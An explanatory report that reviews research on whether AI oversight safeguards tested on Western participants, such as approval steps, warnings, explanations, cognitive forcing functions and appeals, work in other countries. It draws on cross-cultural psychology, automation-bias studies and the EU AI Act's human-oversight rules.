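# Whether AI oversight designs tested on Western users work in other countries

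## Oversight designs, the people they are tested on, and what carrying over means

An oversight design is a feature or procedure meant to help people notice, stop or correct an AI system's errors. Banks, hospitals and welfare offices that use AI systems often have a person review the output before it takes effect, assuming that the person will catch its errors. Researchers have studied for decades how well people do this. Most of their subjects lived in the United States or another Western country, but AI systems are used across the world.

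A bank loan can illustrate the four main kinds of design. Suppose a loan officer receives an application with an AI system's credit score and a recommendation to lend or decline. The bank may require the officer to approve the recommendation before it takes effect, or may let the officer override it. This arrangement is called "human in the loop". The officer's screen may also warn that the system can make mistakes, or that its assessment of this applicant is uncertain. An explanation lists the factors behind the score, such as a short work history or a large existing debt, so that the officer can judge whether the reasoning is sound.

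Approval, warnings and explanations act on the person who uses the system, usually before anything has happened. An appeal comes afterwards and depends on the applicant. Someone the bank has turned down can contest the decision through a complaint, a request for human review or a lawsuit, where the law and the bank's rules allow it. Applicants who never file an appeal get no benefit from it.

### Reliance, and the two ways it goes wrong

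Reliance means acting on a machine's advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this behaviour from trust, which is a state of mind. People can rely on advice they don't trust, because it saves time or reduces their workload. A loan officer with sixty files to clear by Friday may say in a survey that the scoring system is unreliable and still approve every loan it recommends, and the bank's losses depend on those approvals.

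Overreliance is accepting machine advice that is wrong, as when a loan officer declines a sound borrower because the score was mistakenly low. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right, as when the officer overrules a correct score on a hunch. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that underreliance can follow from overconfidence or from having seen the machine fail before, and that it loses whatever benefit the system offered. A raw acceptance rate is therefore hard to interpret. An officer who accepts 95% of recommendations may be careless or may have a very good system, and the only way to tell is to check what the officer did when the advice was wrong.

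Two further terms describe why people overrely. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output without checking it enough. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that psychologists often treat it as a lapse or misplacement of attention, and that it was well documented in aviation long before current AI systems existed. Deference is a general readiness to accept advice because of its source, whether or not the advice is correct. A well-placed warning might help an officer with automation bias, who has not looked closely. It is less clear what a warning would do for a deferential officer, who may have seen the problem and gone along anyway because head office chose the system.

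### How researchers validate a safeguard

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) report a well-known experiment, typical of these tests, in *To Trust or to Think*. They had observed that explanations did little to reduce overreliance. They attributed this to people seldom examining each explanation and instead forming a general impression of how good the system is. They therefore borrowed an idea from medicine, the cognitive forcing function, which interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think at the moment of deciding. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" as older examples from medicine and aviation.

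Participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one low in carbohydrates, choosing each from a list of about ten. The researchers simulated the AI that offered suggestions so that they could control its mistakes. It was right on 75% of the questions. On the rest, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

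Some participants worked without any AI. Others used one of two ordinary interfaces, which showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. One of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. The other three interfaces were the forcing designs. In one, people saw the suggestion only if they clicked for it. In another, they made their own choice before seeing the suggestion and could then revise it. In the last, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

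Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 adults living in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The task took about 15 minutes and paid $2.50. They excluded 61 people, mostly for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate, which left 199. Of those who answered a background survey, 86% had a college degree or were studying for one.

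The forcing designs partly reduced overreliance on the AI. When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary interfaces and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. The share who got that choice right rose from 8% to 27%. People with no AI got it right 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. On the full decision, which covered both the removal and the replacement, overreliance was 30% with the ordinary interfaces and 26% with the forcing designs, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Over all the questions, including those where the AI was right, the forcing designs did not improve accuracy. People got 33% of full decisions correct with them and 35% with the ordinary interfaces. When the AI was wrong, people also did best with the designs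 they liked and trusted least.

Every interface with an AI in the experiment gave an explanation along with the recommendation. The 64% is therefore the rate at which people accepted wrong advice with one safeguard, the explanation, already in place, and the experiment measured what a second safeguard added. It had no baseline rate for people who received AI advice without any safeguard.

Buçinca and colleagues acknowledged as limitations that they had tested a single low-stakes task and that the effective designs were unpopular. They expected the results to generalise broadly because even experts making critical decisions use mental shortcuts. They did not mention that every participant lived in one country. That was normal for the field at the time.

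### Who takes part in the tests

*How WEIRD is CHI?* (Linxen, Sturm and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the 2016–2020 proceedings of CHI, the leading conference on how people use computers. It found that 73% of the findings rested on Western samples, which represent less than 12% of the world's population. More than half of the world's countries, 102 of them, had supplied no participants in those five years. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and a WEIRD sample is drawn from societies of that kind.

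Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, made a similar count for explainable AI, research that tries to make AI outputs understandable to people. They did so because psychologists have found cultural differences in how people explain behaviour. Of the 206 user studies they collected, published between January 2012 and July 2022, 99 (48.1%) did not report where their participants came from or anything else about their cultural background.

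Of the remaining 107 studies, 87 (81.3%) had sampled only WEIRD populations, 9 (8.4%) only non-WEIRD populations and 11 (10.3%) a mixture. The United States appeared in 53 of them, followed by the United Kingdom with 13 and Germany with 12. Only 20 of all 206 studies (9.7%) are known to have tested anyone outside the WEIRD countries. The true number may be higher, since some of the 99 studies that did not give this information could have had diverse samples, and Peters and Carman left out papers in languages other than English.

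They also checked how far researchers generalised. In 75 of the 107 studies (70.1%), the conclusions extended beyond the people studied to "users" or "humans" at large. A single unqualified sentence such as "users prefer X" was enough to count, so the figure partly reflects how academics write. The broad conclusions did not generally come from broad samples, since 63 of the 75 studies had only WEIRD participants. In the full set of 206, 193 did not indicate that culture might limit the results.

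The range of countries studied has improved since 2022, though unevenly. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports a chatbot study with 1,100 people planned across ten countries, including Nigeria, Indonesia, Egypt and Brazil, and in eight languages besides English. However, it examined humanlike design rather than whether people catch errors. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) is closer to oversight, since it tests an interface that adds friction before people get AI help. Its 398 participants came from Canada, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, but all were recruited in English-speaking countries through one online platform, and 97.5% held an undergraduate degree. An Indian graduate who does paid studies online in English may have more in common with an American counterpart than with a loan clerk in rural Bihar, so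 adding countries to a sample does not by itself add the people who will oversee AI there.

Reviews of related fields show the same imbalance. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) reviews studies of trust in robots and virtual characters. It counts 16 with participants from the United States, 15 from Europe and 12 from Asia, and names no country in Africa or Latin America.

### Why the same designs are in use everywhere

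Companies sell software across borders, and a firm that has built one approval screen has an obvious reason to ship it to every customer. Linxen and colleagues observe that technologies inspired by CHI research reach people in many countries, and that readers commonly assume the findings hold for everyone. A bank in Nairobi can therefore end up using a design without anyone having decided that it suits Kenya.

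Law has a similar effect. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems, including systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. It applies to any company that puts such a system on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A developer in California or Bangalore that sells such a system in the EU must therefore build in oversight, and may well sell the same version elsewhere.

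Article 14 is the central provision. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Providers must also enable those people "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly. Approval, warnings and explanations all have some counterpart in the article, while rights to contest a decision are in other provisions.

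These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, postponed them. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed fields, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

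It is uncertain how much the article will achieve, even within Europe. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the provider, which builds the system, has the duty to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias arises at the deployer, the organisation whose staff use the system. They also doubt that awareness is enough, and propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI. Those standards are late, and by October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its publisher keeps up to date. If the remaining standards draw on existing research, most of it will be research with Western participants, and companies will then apply the standards wherever they sell.

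### Three meanings of "carries over"

People who disagree about whether a safeguard works abroad may mean different things by "works". One meaning is that the safeguard effect, the change in behaviour that the safeguard causes, has the same direction in both countries. A stronger claim is that the effect has the same size. A third is that the same number of errors go undetected in both countries with the safeguard in place.

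An invented example shows how these can differ. A bank adds a step in which loan officers record their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation, and it measures how often officers in two countries accept wrong recommendations.

| Invented figures | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted without the safeguard (baseline) | 40% | 70% |
| Wrong advice accepted with the safeguard | 20% | 35% |
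| Relative reduction | one half | one half |
| Reduction in percentage points | 20 | 35 |
| Errors uncaught per 100 wrong recommendations | 20 | 35 |

The safeguard reduces acceptance of wrong advice by the same proportion in both countries, though the reduction in percentage points is larger in country B. The resulting level of protection is quite different. With the safeguard, officers in country B still let through 35 of every 100 errors, not far from the 40 that officers in country A let through without it. To bring country B down to 20, the safeguard would have to cut acceptance of wrong advice by about 71% instead of 50%.

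The arithmetic behind the table is short:

uncaught errors = wrong recommendations × baseline × (1 − relative reduction)

A study that measures only the relative reduction in a new country leaves the other two terms unknown. The baseline depends on the people and their workplace. The number of wrong recommendations depends on the AI system and can also differ between countries. If the bank trained its system on borrowers in country A and the system errs twice as often in country B, a thousand applications would leave 70 errors uncaught in country B, compared with 20 in country A.

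A pattern like the invented one appeared within the American sample. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants by "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys mental effort. Among those high in the trait, the forcing designs lowered overreliance on the first choice from 77% to 57%. Among those low in it, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, both are relative cuts of about 26%, but the first group still followed the AI's wrong advice 20 percentage points more often. This was partly because the second group made more mistakes of their own that did not match the AI's. If baselines differ this much among Americans doing the same fifteen-minute task, there is little reason to expect them to be the same across countries.

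Which meaning of "carrying over" matters depends on who is asking. A psychologist who wants to know whether a mental mechanism is general can learn a good deal from the direction of an effect alone. A regulator, or an applicant with a wrongly low score, needs to know about uncaught errors. Even the direction is uncertain for forcing designs, because *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which they may have made automation bias worse.

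An evaluation should count rejected correct recommendations as well as uncaught errors, because a safeguard can lower acceptance of wrong advice simply by making people more suspicious of all advice. In the country B example, 100 of the 1,000 applications get a wrong recommendation, and the safeguard prevents 35 wrong acceptances. If it also lowers acceptance of the 900 correct recommendations from 95% to 90%, officers wrongly reject 45 more of them, and the bank makes ten more bad decisions than it did without the safeguard.

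The 2021 experiment offers weak evidence of this trade-off. When people chose which ingredient to remove, the forcing designs raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong. That would have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points if accuracy on the other questions had stayed the same, but overall accuracy rose by only one point, from 56% to 57%. These rounded averages imply that when the AI was right, people using the forcing designs were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people using the ordinary interfaces. The calculation is rough and the gap may be noise, but it is consistent with the forcing designs moving some people from overreliance to underreliance. In a country where loan officers already often overrule good recommendations, such a design would prevent fewer wrong acceptances and could mostly add wrong rejections.

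## Four views on whether the designs carry over

Few researchers have tested the same oversight design in several countries, so people who disagree about whether the designs carry over take much of their evidence from other fields, such as misinformation, general psychology, aviation and law. They also tend to have different designs in mind. The most optimistic argument relies on research on short on-screen messages, and the more doubtful ones on research on explanations, complaints and court decisions.

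### The psychology is shared

The optimistic argument assumes that people everywhere make some of the same mental slips, such as acting on a claim without considering whether it is true, and that a well-designed safeguard works by correcting one of these slips. If both assumptions hold, a safeguard that helps Americans should also help anyone else who makes the same slip, whatever they believe about authority or machines.

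*Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* (Arechar, Allen and colleagues, 2023) found that brief prompts and tips generally improved the quality of the news people were willing to share. The researchers wrote that interventions developed on WEIRD samples may transcend cultural differences, "so long as they are rooted in basic psychological mechanisms". A warning that an AI system can err is similar to their prompt, since it also draws attention to accuracy. This is only an analogy, because nobody in the experiment was checking a machine's advice.

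A reminder to think about accuracy can help only people who would recognise the error if they thought about it. A loan officer with no payslips or bank statements to check the score against can be fully attentive and still approve a wrong recommendation. Arechar and colleagues accept that their prompt helped more in some countries than in others for reasons like this. Someone can therefore believe that people in different countries share the same psychology and still expect the benefit to vary in size.

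Broader support comes from projects that repeat published psychology experiments in many places at once. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) starts with a common puzzle in which two researchers run the same experiment and only one finds an effect. Their participants may differ in some important way, but with small samples the results could also differ by chance alone. It takes many samples to tell these explanations apart.

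The team repeated 28 experiments, including some whose results psychologists expected to vary from place to place. They ran each one in about half of 125 samples, which included 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. The size of the results depended more on the effect being studied than on who took part or where. For 11 of the 28 effects, the results varied across samples by more than chance would readily explain, but the variation was mostly slight and was moderate for only one effect. The team also found little difference between WEIRD and less WEIRD samples. An earlier project with 13 effects and 36 samples had similar results.

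This uniformity arises partly because many of the effects were close to zero everywhere, which left them little room to vary. Only 15 of the 28 experiments produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction, and the median effect fell from 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. Most of the 11 effects that did vary were among the largest. A safeguard worth exporting would also need a large effect, so it may be more likely to vary between countries. Klein and colleagues also caution that they did not choose the 28 effects at random and that the set is not representative.

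The samples came from 36 countries but were more alike than that number suggests. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, point out that 39% of the participants came from samples in the United States. The other participants were also recruited through universities and Mechanical Turk, which favour educated people who are familiar with computers. The comparison between WEIRD and less WEIRD samples sorted whole countries into two groups, and it put Chile with Germany and Sweden but South Africa with China and India. The critics' simulations suggested that the project was unlikely to detect cultural differences even if they existed.

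However, when the critics reanalysed the data with other measures of culture, the conclusions barely changed. *Many Labs 2* is therefore reasonable evidence that educated people in many countries respond similarly to a range of short experiments, but weak evidence about the more than 700 million adults who, as Schimmelpfennig and colleagues note, have never been to school. AI systems will help decide some of these adults' applications for loans or benefits.

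### Culture changes how people respond

The case for adapting designs starts from Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' claim that people learn how to think, feel and reason from those around them. If so, they may also learn how to respond to an instruction, a warning or an explanation. A design that suits the habits of one society could then fail or even backfire in another.

A researcher analysed surveys of 9,400 airline pilots in 19 countries and found national differences in power distance, which is how far people accept unequal power and expect to follow superiors. The researcher concluded that "one size fits all" training was inappropriate. If culture still matters among people who share such a demanding profession, it could well matter among loan officers.

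Peters and Carman apply this reasoning to AI explanations. Psychologists have found that people in the United States and other individualist societies tend to explain behaviour by a person's beliefs, attitudes or character. People in more collectivist societies, including India, China, Korea and Saudi Arabia, more often cite social norms and circumstances. One observer might explain a bank robbery by the robber's desires, and another by economic hardship.

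Most AI explanations cite factors inside the system. Of the 206 user studies in the review, 183 focused on explanations of this kind, and only seven considered explanations that cited social rules, context or social functions. For example, a tool that recommends exercises shows the message "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise". Peters and Carman suggest referring to other people instead, by saying that the exercise suited most users at the same level. They infer that many people in collectivist societies may find the usual explanations unsatisfactory and trust them less. By one estimate, these societies hold 70% of the world's population.

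Peters and Carman acknowledge that no data existed to test this inference when they wrote, and none of the 206 studies compared how people respond to the two kinds of explanation. They also warn against treating whole countries as individualist or collectivist, since people within a country differ widely. Klein and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, cite some evidence for the psychological premise that people in Western cultures are more likely than people in Eastern cultures to explain behaviour by a person's character.

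That premise leads to a better safeguard only if two further assumptions hold. The first is that these habits extend to software, which they may not, since psychologists observed them when people explained the conduct of other people. The second is that an explanation people find satisfying helps them catch errors, and it may not. In the American experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people handled wrong advice best when using the designs they liked least. An explanation adapted to local preferences could make a wrong credit score easier to accept.

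*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* has more direct evidence that the same design can have opposite effects. Making a chatbot more humanlike raised reported trust in Brazil, while one version lowered it in Japan. The paper recommends culturally adaptive rules instead of universal restrictions. It calls the country results exploratory because only about 100 people in each country used each version of the chatbot. The caution in *Many Labs 2* applies to groups that small, since chance can be mistaken for a real difference between populations.

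### Institutions decide who can use a safeguard

Other researchers put less weight on how people think and more on what they can do. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) explains why evidence of unfair facial recognition led to bans and moratoria in the United States. Researchers there could draw on decades of work on measuring differences between groups and had access to public datasets and freedom-of-information laws. Companies were fairly responsive to reports of bias, journalists investigated the systems, and some government representatives followed technology policy closely.

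Sambasivan and colleagues argue that much of the world may lack these conditions, so methods that depend on them may fail to keep AI in check there. The experts they interviewed described remedies in India as practically non-existent. Sambasivan and colleagues therefore think that adjusting a model to meet local standards of fairness, with no other change, could be "window dressing". The same could be true if a bank translates its appeal form into Hindi but doesn't read the appeals.

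For appeals, the argument can be written as a product:

errors corrected = wrong decisions × share contested × share of contests that succeed

Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank wrongly refuses 100 applicants in each of two countries. In the first, 40% contest the refusal and half of those succeed, which corrects 20 errors. In the second, 10% contest and a tenth of those succeed, which corrects one. If a publicity campaign raised the share who contest in the second country to 40%, complaints would still correct only four errors. People who see that complaints rarely succeed also have little reason to file one, so an outsider could mistake a sensible judgement about the odds for a culture of acceptance.

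The same reasoning applies to people who review AI output at work. A clerk who could lose a bonus or a job for overruling the system has a reason to approve its recommendations, whether or not the clerk respects machines. A researcher who looked only at the clerk's approval rate might mistake this for deference.

Attitudes also matter in this account. The experts described high trust in automation in India. Sambasivan and colleagues connect this trust to enthusiasm for AI in government and the media, and to a shortage of journalists, researchers and activists who question high-stakes systems. If they are right, the trust has partly institutional causes. Interviews with experts can show how remedies fail, but not how much more often people would contest decisions if the remedies worked.

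Research that could settle the matter is scarce. A 2022 review by Okolo and colleagues, which Peters and Carman cite, found only three papers on explainable AI that involved or engaged with communities in the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

### The safeguards are weak in the West too

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, disputes that the designs work well even in the countries where researchers first tested them, a possibility that the preceding arguments all leave open. Green examined 41 policies, including laws, proposals and guidance documents, that call for people to oversee government algorithms. They include laws from Kenya, South Africa, Brazil and Uganda, several of which resemble the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Requirements for human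 oversight have thus already spread between countries, whether or not such oversight works.

Twenty of the 41 documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Green argues that an agency can get around such a rule by having an employee sign off on every output. Twelve of these policies also give people a right to human review of an automated decision, but the person must ask for it after the harm has occurred, and many people lack the means or knowledge to do so. Green's argument here is similar to that of Sambasivan and colleagues, except that the obstacle exists in rich countries as well.

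Another 14 documents rely on human discretion. Green cites evidence that people often use it badly. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green reports one case with a better result, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

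The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" oversight, by people who can override the system, understand it and avoid depending on it. Explanations are a common proposal for improving understanding, but Green cites studies in which they did not help people use predictions better and sometimes made them trust wrong predictions more. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Green sees a deeper problem in the task itself. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the original prediction.

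In Green's account, a warning also fails in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as the score came with a list of concerns about the tool and judges kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to use the score if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court has not dealt with its errors.

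Green argues that weak oversight can also do harm because it makes flawed systems look safe and moves the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. If Green is right, a country that copies the safeguard could end up worse off than one that copies nothing, because officials may approve a system they would otherwise have rejected.

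Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and give evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without democratic approval. This would place the burden of proof on the agency, but it requires a public that can obtain information and press officials for answers. Sambasivan and colleagues find these conditions lacking in India, so Green's proposal may be harder to apply in other countries than the safeguards it would replace.

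Green shows that people do not oversee algorithms reliably, but this does not mean that nothing works. The forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested produced a partial improvement. Green accepts that such designs can help and treats the upper limit of human oversight as an open question. However, the median effect in the *Many Labs 2* replications was small, which is a reason to expect that some safeguards will look weaker when other teams retest them, even in the same country.

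### Where the four views part

The four views differ on three questions. The first is whether baselines differ between countries, both in how often people accept wrong advice and in how often they contest decisions. The second is whether safeguards have different effects in different countries. The third is whether any differences come from disposition, such as a learned habit of deferring, or from circumstance, such as workload, the risk of punishment or the cost of a complaint. None of the researchers stated their predictions in exactly this form, but the predictions below follow from their arguments.

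| View | Do baselines differ? | Do safeguard effects differ? | Disposition or circumstance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The psychology is shared | Yes, sometimes widely | Same direction; the size depends on how common the targeted slip is | Mostly circumstance, and some apparent differences are chance |
| Culture changes responses | Yes | Yes, and the direction can reverse | Mostly disposition |
| Institutions decide | Yes, especially for contesting | Yes; appeals achieve little where complaints rarely succeed | Mostly circumstance |
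| Safeguards are weak everywhere | Possibly, but many errors get through in every country | Little, because the effects are small or unreliable everywhere | Mostly circumstance: the task and the system are at fault |

All four views are compatible with baselines that differ between countries, so finding that people in one country accept more wrong advice than people in another would do little to settle the dispute.

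Safeguard effects are more informative. To measure them, researchers have to randomly assign people in each country to work with or without the safeguard. If a design reduced overreliance in one country and increased it in another, and the result held up in large samples, it would favour the cultural view most. Similar reductions in many countries would favour the shared-psychology view. Very small reductions everywhere, including in the United States, would favour Green's view.

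Disposition and circumstance are the hardest to separate because they can produce identical behaviour. An applicant who does not contest a refusal may respect the bank's judgement, or may know that nobody answers the complaints line. Researchers could test this by changing the circumstances of a randomly chosen group, for example by giving some refused applicants free help with an appeal. If many more of them contest, the cost or difficulty of appealing was holding them back. If few do, disposition becomes a more likely explanation, though applicants might also turn down the help because they still expect to lose.

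## Whether people outside the West defer more to automated advice

All four views allow baselines to differ between countries. A common claim is that people outside the West defer more to machines. If so, a loan officer in India or Turkey will accept more wrong recommendations than an American one when the bank has no safeguards in place. Surveys give this claim some support, but experiments, which record what people do with advice, give it much less.

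### What people say about AI

Some of the early evidence comes from airline pilots. In 1997 Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt reported a survey of 5,879 pilots in 12 nations. The pilots' views of automation varied far more between nations than between airlines. Pilots everywhere do much the same job, often in the same models of aircraft, so the aircraft probably did not cause the differences between nations.

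The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran a much larger survey, this one of the general public, with more than 48,000 respondents in 47 countries (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*). In emerging economies, 57% trusted AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. People in emerging economies were also more likely to use AI regularly (80% against 58%), to have had some training in it (50% against 32%) and to believe they could use it effectively (74% against 51%).

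These figures compare poorer economies with richer ones. The richer group includes Japan and South Korea, so this is not a comparison of the West with the rest of the world. Gillespie and colleagues also found that people who were younger, university-educated, better paid or trained in AI reported more trust. A country with a young population, or one where the survey mostly reached educated people, could therefore show high trust for reasons unrelated to its culture.

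The survey also asked employees how they use AI at work. Two in three said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes because of AI. These answers are closer to a measure of overreliance than answers about trust are, although people who never check the output may not know how many mistakes they have made. The two-thirds figure combines employees from all the countries, but it is so high that the habit must be common in rich countries too.

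Some of the strongest descriptions of deference come from research in India. Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022), in *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, interviewed 32 people and surveyed 459, of whom 79.2% indicated that they accepted AI decisions. The researchers concluded that AI had "authority" in India, meaning that it could legitimately influence people's actions without adequate evidence of its capabilities. They attributed this to faith in the system, forgiveness of its errors, self-blame and gratitude. Self-blame matters for oversight because a user who thinks a bad result was their own fault has little reason to report it.

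People may defer to a machine partly because of what they compare it with. Experts told Sambasivan and colleagues that Indians saw public-sector AI as a way to overcome long-standing inefficiency in delivering public resources, and that AI gained authority because people saw it as neutral and free of human involvement. Someone who expects an official to be slow or biased may prefer a machine without believing it is especially accurate.

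Kapania and colleagues had no comparison group in another country, so they contrasted their results with earlier research in communities that were sceptical of AI. Their survey also measured acceptance in general, so it cannot show how often people would follow a particular piece of wrong advice. Later work has sometimes omitted these limits. For example, *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) cites the research for the claim that users in India often treat AI judgements as correct and safe whatever the stakes.

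Interviews in *Where Information Comes From*, a report by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, suggest that people use chatbots uncritically in the United States as well as in India. Interviewees in both countries largely assumed that a chatbot's answers accurately reflected the sources it linked to.

People who report high trust in AI can also worry about it. In *Nteasee* (2024), a study of attitudes to health AI in Africa, 74–78% of respondents from the general population said they would be likely to trust a health intervention that used AI. Yet 89% had concerns, including 47% who were at least moderately concerned. It is hard to predict from such answers whether a patient would question a chatbot's advice.

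### What theories of culture predict

Many cross-country studies of automation use the cultural dimensions of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who scored countries on several values. Power distance is the dimension most obviously related to deference. If people treat a machine as an authority, those from societies with high power distance should trust it quickly and watch less closely for its errors.

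Two other dimensions, individualism and uncertainty avoidance, could matter. People in individualist societies mainly look after themselves and their close family, while people in collectivist societies belong to groups that protect them in return for loyalty. A collectivist may see advice as help, while an individualist may see it as a threat to their independence. Uncertainty avoidance, or discomfort with unclear or unpredictable situations, could affect how people react to a machine that sometimes fails.

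The psychologists Leung and Cohen objected that Hofstede's scores do not capture how far individuals follow their culture's norms in particular situations. They instead distinguished three types of culture. In "dignity" cultures, common in North America and Western Europe, people judge their own worth and tend to trust others until they have a reason not to. In the "face" cultures of East Asia, a person's worth depends on their role in a stable hierarchy. In the "honour" cultures of the Middle East, Latin America and the Mediterranean, people have to defend their standing and are slow to trust.

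Predictions from these theories can conflict. Chien, Lewis and colleagues used both schemes in *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*. They wrote that people from societies with high power distance should be slow to trust again after a failure, but they also predicted that Taiwanese operators would recover their trust in a machine faster than Americans because of Taiwan's high power distance. They expected Turkish operators to recover slowest because Turkey has an honour culture, even though its power distance is higher than Taiwan's. Theories this flexible can provide a cultural explanation for almost any result.

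In *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, Schultze and Chen (2025) write that researchers often choose two countries that differ on one dimension, usually individualism, and attribute any difference in behaviour to it. But the countries normally differ on other dimensions too, such as power distance, which is closely correlated with individualism. They may also differ in schooling, wages and experience with software, which are not among Hofstede's cultural dimensions.

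### The same drones in three countries

Chien and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that recorded how people in several countries responded to both right and wrong advice from a machine. The 360 participants were students, 120 from a single university in each of the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. None had supervised drones before. After 20 minutes of training, each student supervised five simulated drones in two ten-minute sessions.

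When a drone reached its destination, students had to decide whether an assigned target was in the picture. A program called the target finder helped by marking the picture with a coloured border. Red meant a target was likely, yellow meant the program was less certain, and green meant a target was unlikely. With a red or yellow border, the program also drew a box around the suspected target. Students could click "Check" for a sharper picture, which took three seconds to appear. They then chose to attack or move on, and learned whether they had been right.

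The researchers told all the students that the automation was fairly reliable but not perfect. Red and green signals were right 80% of the time for all students. Yellow signals were right 80% of the time for some students and 20% for the others. The drones flew twice as fast in one session as in the other, which gave students more pictures to judge in the same time.

| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
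|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstede's power distance score | 40 | 58 | 66 |
| Trust in automation before the task (1–5) | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |
| Pictures checked before deciding | 48% | 51% | 42% |
| Targets identified correctly | 82% | 80% | 76% |
| Followed the machine after its first failure | 56% | 65% | 62% |
| Followed it after its first failure and were wrong | 33% | 34% | 45% |

Initial trust was highest among the American students, whose country had the lowest power distance, and lowest among students from the country with the highest. A simple theory of deference to authority would predict the reverse. But the American students did not then follow the machine more. Country had no significant effect on how often students agreed with red and yellow alerts and accounted for 0.3% of the variation, while the machine's reliability accounted for 77%.

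Much of that 77% follows from how agreement is calculated. A student who ignored the colours and always identified the target correctly would agree with 80% of both red and yellow alerts when yellow alerts were right 80% of the time. When yellow alerts were right only 20% of the time, the same student would agree with 80% of red alerts but 20% of yellow ones, or about 50% overall if the two colours were equally common. The student's agreement would fall by 30 percentage points even though they never relied on the machine. The experiment therefore does not show that reliability matters hundreds of times more than culture.

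Turkish students agreed with fewer of the correct alerts than the other two groups, and with more of the false alarms than the Americans. These differences roughly cancelled out, leaving no overall difference between countries. A deferential person would agree more often with both kinds of alert, so this pattern looks more like difficulty in telling correct alerts from false alarms. The Turkish students also checked fewer pictures. Chien and colleagues concluded that they complied as much as the others but used the automation less effectively.

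The strongest evidence for a national difference in overreliance comes from the decision after the machine's first failure. Turkish students followed wrong advice in 45% of all these decisions, including those where the machine was right, compared with 33% for Americans and 34% for Taiwanese. A rough calculation from the rounded figures suggests that when the advice was wrong, Americans accepted it about half the time, Taiwanese about three-fifths of the time and Turks about two-thirds of the time.

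That order matches the countries' power distance scores, but the evidence is limited. Each student contributed only one such decision per session. Judging from the figures, the machine was also wrong in more than half of these decisions, far more often than in the sessions as a whole. The Turkish students had trusted the machine least from the start, so trust does not explain why they followed it.

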